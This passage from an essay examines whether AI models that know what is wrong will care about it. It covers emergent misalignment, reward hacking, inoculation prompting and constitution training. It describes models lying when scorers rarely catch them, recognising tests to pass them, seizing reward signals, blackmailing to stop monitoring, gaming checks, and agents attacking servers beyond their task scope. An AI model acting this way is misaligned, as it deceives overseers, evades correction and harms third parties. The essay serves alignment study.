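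Even then, the model's answers wouldn't show how it would act. A written dilemma usually lists the options and states their consequences as certain. A model working with a goal and tools has to recognize that a moral question has come up, predict the consequences of its actions, and choose what to do while working on another task. The models that chose blackmail in Anthropic's tests often reasoned that the stakes were high, although they were only pursuing a goal at a fictional company. A model could reject every statement on the Oxford scale about sacrificing innocent people and still harm someone for a goal that wouldn't justify the harm even on utilitarian grounds.

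## Knowing what is wrong and caring about it

According to the fourth and fifth steps of the argument, a machine behaves badly because it doesn't know why an act is wrong, or how wrong it is. Many of the people most worried about AI instead expect a capable machine to know what people consider wrong at least as well as people do, but doubt that this knowledge will guide what it does.

### A machine that knows what its makers meant

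Alexander's imaginary cancer-curing machine may know that nobody wants it to launch the missiles. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) uses a similar example to argue that working out what people intend and being motivated by it depend on separate parts of a machine, and that building the first does not produce the second.

A machine that has learned from examples to value happy people, like the one Hibbard proposed, could ask its engineers about cases the examples leave open. It might ask about the wind and the height of the ground for so long that the engineers stop answering before it asks whether the people need brains. A machine that understood people well could infer that they care more about having brains than about the wind. But this helps only if the engineers have made that knowledge affect what the machine values, which Soares thinks is the hard part.

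One approach is to build a machine that works out what its operator wants and then tries to bring it about. Soares describes an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon him somewhere dangerous, use the resources it saves to make the operator's life more pleasant, and report that the friend is safe. If the machine has learned to value whatever the operator is pleased to see, it will prefer the second plan. The problem is what the machine values rather than what it knows, since it would have trouble writing a convincing false report if it couldn't tell a safe friend from an abandoned one.

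Yudkowsky takes a similar position in his dialogue with Alexander. Alexander proposed copying whatever leads children who are punished for stealing to learn a real law against it. Yudkowsky replied that he thought he understood that part, and that knowing it did not solve his problems. He had said at the start that many things would go wrong at once, so people would not be safe even if one or three of them went as they do in ordinary children. He gives reasons for expecting a machine's motives to differ from a child's, but does much less to show how many of these things would have to go right for people to be safe.

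The objection is that a machine could know what is wrong without caring about it. Even if that is correct, knowledge still matters. A nurse who cares deeply about her patients but believes that bleeding cures a fever will harm them.

### Whether a judgement has to motivate

Philosophers called motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motivation to avoid it, though temptation may be stronger. If a woman says that eating meat is wrong but orders a steak and feels no reluctance or guilt, they would doubt that she believes what she says. Externalists think she may believe it and simply not care. For them, a moral judgement affects conduct only in someone who also wants to do right.

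Internalists point out that people's motives closely follow changes in their moral views. If a friend persuades someone that keeping hens in cages is wrong, we expect that person to become at least slightly less willing to buy eggs from caged hens. Externalists can explain this by a general wish to do right, which most people have. Internalists reply that this explanation makes good people seem rather cold. A woman who visits her brother in hospital usually goes because he is lonely, and he might be hurt to learn that she came only because it was the right thing to do.

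Severe depression is a good example for the externalists. A depressed man may be sure that he ought to ring his mother on her birthday and yet feel no inclination to do it. Many internalists therefore make a weaker claim, that moral judgements motivate people whose minds are working normally. This is more plausible, but nobody knows what would count as working normally in a machine.

Internalists can also say that the woman with the steak only means that other people call eating meat wrong, as an atheist might call an act a sin. A language model could easily be using moral words this way, since it learned them by predicting what people write. On the internalist view, a machine that isn't moved by its moral answers makes no moral judgements, however good those answers are, while on the externalist view it makes moral judgements but isn't moved by them. Either way, its developers have to deal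 with a machine whose moral answers don't guide what it does.

Psychopaths are the usual test case for whether a person can know right from wrong without caring about it. Psychologists have asked prisoners with psychopathic traits questions like those Turiel and Smetana asked children, to see whether the prisoners distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. The results conflict and are hard to interpret. A prisoner who says that every act he is asked about would be wrong even if the rules allowed it may be unable to tell the two kinds of rule apart, or may be trying to impress the people who decide when he is released.

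If psychopaths really cannot tell the difference, people may need to care about victims to learn morality properly. Whether or not that is true, machines can apparently learn moral verdicts in another way. Language models give the usual verdict on most everyday acts, and no one has shown that they have ever felt sorry for anybody. This weakens the hope that we could recognize an uncaring machine by its mistakes.

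### What correction can reach

The earlier Bayesian calculation showed that a learner cannot tell "stealing is wrong" from "stealing is bad only if seen" when the only thefts punished are those somebody sees. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, because a scorer can penalize only the misconduct it notices.

Suppose a lie earns a model 10 points if the scorer misses it and costs 20 if the scorer spots it. If the scorer spots a share *p* of lies, the average lie is worth

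10 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p* = 10 − 30*p*

points, so lying pays whenever the scorer catches fewer than a third of lies. Raising the penalty to 90 points brings the threshold down to a tenth. But no penalty, however large, touches a lie that the scorer never spots.

Where the scorer catches most lies, training could equally produce a model that is simply honest and never learns this calculation, because a model that never lies does just as well as one that lies only when it is safe. Alexander's clumsy child becomes honest in roughly this way. The two models behave differently only when they get a chance to lie at little risk, and a more capable model will have more of these chances and be better at recognising them. In the extreme case, Soares thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine that worked for a reward signal would behave as intended only until it could take control of the signal.

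Yudkowsky makes a more general point about training while discussing a system that plays Minecraft. If engineers train the system in the exact world where it will later play, and score everything they care about, any flaw in its aims that makes it play worse will show up during training, and training can remove it. He traces nearly all the difficulties of alignment to cases where engineers can't do this, because they can't score what they want or can't train the system in the conditions where it will work. For example, nobody can safely let a machine practice holding power that no one could take away, so training can't correct how it uses that power.

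Testing has the same weakness. As Soares points out, a machine that knows its operators disapprove of its aims may pass every test, because passing is its only way out of testing. Suppose a model secretly breaks rules in 10% of tests before training and 1% afterwards. It may have become much more honest. Or it may be as willing to break rules as before, but have learned to recognise nine tests out of ten and behave well in those, which would also cut the rate to 1%. In real work that did not look like a test, it would break rules 1% of the time if it had become more honest, but 10% of the time if it had only learned to recognise tests.

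In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on training models against covert misbehaviour, but the models could sometimes recognise the tests. There is some evidence that the training lasts. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes its effect as weakening only slightly when developers trained the models further to improve their abilities. But the result would look the same if what lasted was partly a habit of behaving well in tests.

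### What a model learns from bad code

The two possible lessons discussed so far are "do not do it" and "do not get caught". Fine-tuning experiments suggest that models can also draw much broader lessons from a few examples of conduct, including what sort of character they are supposed to be.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming answers that contained security holes. The users had not asked for the holes, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model built for programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues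 report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that GPT-4o gave bad answers to about 20% of the test questions, and to 65% when the wording resembled a programming task.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, which had no such effect. They trained others on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. These models did not turn bad in general either. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains why an assistant would write such code, without assuming bad intentions.

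The same insecure code could teach a model different lessons depending on whether someone asked for it. Suppose a helpful assistant would slip an unrequested security hole into one program in 100, and a malicious one into half of them. The malicious assistant is then 50 times as likely to produce each such example. If a teacher had asked for flawed code, both assistants would supply it, so the example wouldn't be evidence for either. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, but it strengthens whatever in the model made the example more probable. After pretraining on so many stories about villains, part of that may be something like a malicious character.

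If this explanation is right, the spread of misconduct depends on moral knowledge. Security holes and bad medical advice have little in common except that a person who wished others harm might supply both. A model that did not connect them would have learned only to write insecure code. Knowing what people consider wrong can therefore make a model worse, because it can infer what else a bad character would do. The same knowledge should help a model generalize from good examples, as it seems to have done when Anthropic trained a model to give ethical advice and the model's own conduct improved.

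Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing good examples with the bad ones may only hide the damage from ordinary tests. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained something poisonous, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no bad answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 25% when it was told to format its answer like code.

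Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better but didn't remove the problem completely. After 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, the rate under the code-like instructions was only 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without those instructions. The educational examples were also less harmless than they had seemed. After training on them, GPT-4.1 gave bad answers to 7.1% of questions that came with a similar classroom explanation, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

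A boy who has learned to cheat at football may likewise be honest everywhere else, and his teachers could watch him in class for years without finding out. Developers who do not know which of their training examples were bad are in a worse position, because they do not know which situations to check for bad behavior.

### When the cheating is allowed

Few developers would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code. Reward hacking is a more realistic source of bad examples because it can happen by accident whenever a scoring program has a flaw. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models they had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) says that the models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, tried to undermine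 oversight and sabotaged research on AI safety.

Anthropic then told the models during training that the cheating was acceptable, a technique researchers call inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, according to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues. The tests that followed did not repeat the permission, so the improvement did not depend on the models having just been told that the rules were relaxed.

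This makes more sense if the model learns from what an act is taken to mean, as well as from whether it is rewarded. If training only made rewarded acts more likely, the result would be odd, because the model earned its reward by cheating in both cases. A boy whose grandfather teaches him a card game in which players are supposed to bluff can deceive his whole family, and enjoy winning, without concluding that lying is all right. If he had won by hiding cards up his sleeve, knowing that this was forbidden, and everyone had praised him, he might have drawn a very different conclusion about how much rules matter. Similarly, the children in the forbidden-toy experiment all obeyed, but what they learned from obeying depended on the threat.

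The comparison with the boy has limits. He can ask his grandfather whether bluffing is allowed in other games, and he already cares somewhat about honesty, which the game doesn't change. In the model, permission may only stop the training from strengthening a character that the model associates with cheating. That would still keep the model from learning the wider lesson, but it wouldn't give the model any reason to be honest.

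Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment outside Anthropic, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The researchers then scored them for misconduct, such as blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague. Models that had cheated without permission misbehaved more than models that never learned to cheat, while those that had cheated with permission scored about the same as that group. The UK AI Security Institute, however, found no measurable benefit from permission in the models it tested, so developers can't count on it.

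Jose and Stastny also tested whether a developer could give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a respectable way to help developers find flaws. Afterwards it spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate, and approved of its own cheating when shown examples. After they then trained it on the flawed tasks, it became more broadly misaligned than the models that had received neither the documents nor the permission. Its combined scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

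The documents had changed what the model said about cheating but not what it learned from cheating. Jose and Stastny suspect that pretraining had already connected cheating with bad character too firmly for the documents to undo. Documents could still create a new connection. When some described reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences, a model that later learned to hack began to reason that way more often. Jose and Stastny tested only one model on one set of tasks, and developers may use far more text than they did. Still, their result is a reason not to judge what a model has internalized by asking for its opinions, even when it defends them well.

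### Rules and excuses

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by giving a model a good character before any flawed reward can corrupt it. Khursheed and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They taught it a short constitution with five rules, which were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so they made it easy to check whether the training had worked. The training worked, as the trained models nearly always picked the right cheese. They also gave fewer harmful answers than the original.

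The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 rounds of this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, while the models with a constitution did so for 60%. After 120 rounds, their rates differed little. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on some of the other requests held the rate to 65%. A model trained without the rule against harm resisted for about as long, so even the early delay did not come from that rule.

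The models with a constitution had not forgotten their rules. In 92% of the cases in which they gave a harmful answer, they first argued in their written reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued like this in only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary mathematics problem. Teaching the rules had therefore mainly changed what the models wrote on the way to breaking them. (One could take the excuses as a sign that the rules still had some hold, as they do on a person who needs an excuse before he can cheat. But if so, it was too weak to stop the models.)

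Giving reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that explanations helped, but the reasons here were poor. In the version with the fullest explanation, the model was supposed to avoid serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems. A child told not to hit her brother because it would damage the family's reputation might also look for a chance to hit him when nobody would find out. The experiment doesn't show whether a better reason, about the people who would get hurt, would have held up longer.

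Outside such experiments, models have also broken rules they knew. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on an attack by OpenAI agents on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. Khursheed and colleagues also mention a Claude model that kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were only simulated. They suggest that training that rewards rule-breaking could be one cause of such incidents.

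OpenAI's agents evidently knew the limits of their authority and exceeded them. This supports the objection that knowledge isn't enough, but knowing that an action is out of scope is very different from knowing how serious it is. A contractor who uses a client's kettle without asking also exceeds his authority, but the breach is minor.

The Claude case is harder to interpret. If the model believed that its targets were simulated, it made a factual mistake, like a soldier who fires because someone lied to him about who is in front of him. Models spend much of their training in simulations, so the belief would not be absurd. But someone who cared about the possible victims would want to be very sure before continuing. Mistaken beliefs also deserve more suspicion when they happen to permit what someone was about to do anyway.

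### Decent motives by imitation

The best reason for optimism is that language models begin by imitating people. A model that has learned to predict what a conscientious accountant would write will tend to refuse to help with fraud when the accountant would refuse, without a scorer first having to catch the model helping. This influence on the model's conduct doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything.

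Byrnes accepts this for current models but expects later machines to be far worse. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an imaginary conversation with an optimist about artificial superintelligence, he argues that today's language models aren't ruthless because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless.

Byrnes worries about abilities that imitation cannot supply. A machine that runs companies for years or invents new sciences has to find effective actions that nobody has shown it. Byrnes thinks it can do this only by having preferences about the future and searching for actions that bring them about. He calls this consequentialism, meaning a way of choosing actions rather than a moral theory. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a kitchen blender. An ordinary blender blends apples well but has no goal. If a blender spat out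 oranges, got down from the counter and broke into the fridge for apples, and did this in several different kitchens, we could reasonably say that it was trying to get apples blended.

According to Byrnes, machines that search in this way become ruthless unless their designers take special care. They turn "it's good if the human is happy" into a plan to drug people, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". The calculation about undetected lies shows how the second change could happen. Most people also pursue goals over many years without becoming ruthless, which Byrnes credits to their evolved social instincts. He does not think anyone yet knows how to give a machine an equivalent.

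He therefore expects trouble whichever way the technology develops. If language models keep relying on imitation, he thinks they will never become superintelligent, but some other kind of machine eventually will. If developers do find a way to take language models far beyond what people have written, he thinks it can only be by making them much more consequentialist. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up new sciences as humanity has done, they would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this selection could work for so long only if it favoured ideas that achieved results, and that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries.

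A commenter objected that people in such a box would also keep the ideas that worked, and would still have their consciences. A model that imitated people well enough might also imitate how they learn and invent, including the limits they observe while doing it. Byrnes replied that models are good at imitating what someone knows before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between. The disagreement is largely about what future models will be able to learn from people, so the politeness of current models can't settle it.

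The same commenter noted that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, so Byrnes's account of where models get their abilities may be going out of date. If it is, his warning applies sooner than he expects. But reinforcement learning does not always undo good conduct. Khursheed and colleagues cite work in which the effects of training on constitutional documents survived later reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and other work in which the effects of similar early training disappeared when developers trained for ability. In their own experiment the effects of the constitution faded quickly, but there they rewarded the models directly for breaking its rules. Even then, some of the effects survived. The models that had learned to cheat at programming still cheated less than the original model on written tasks, such as composing a thank-you note for a scorer that counts phrases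 like "grateful".
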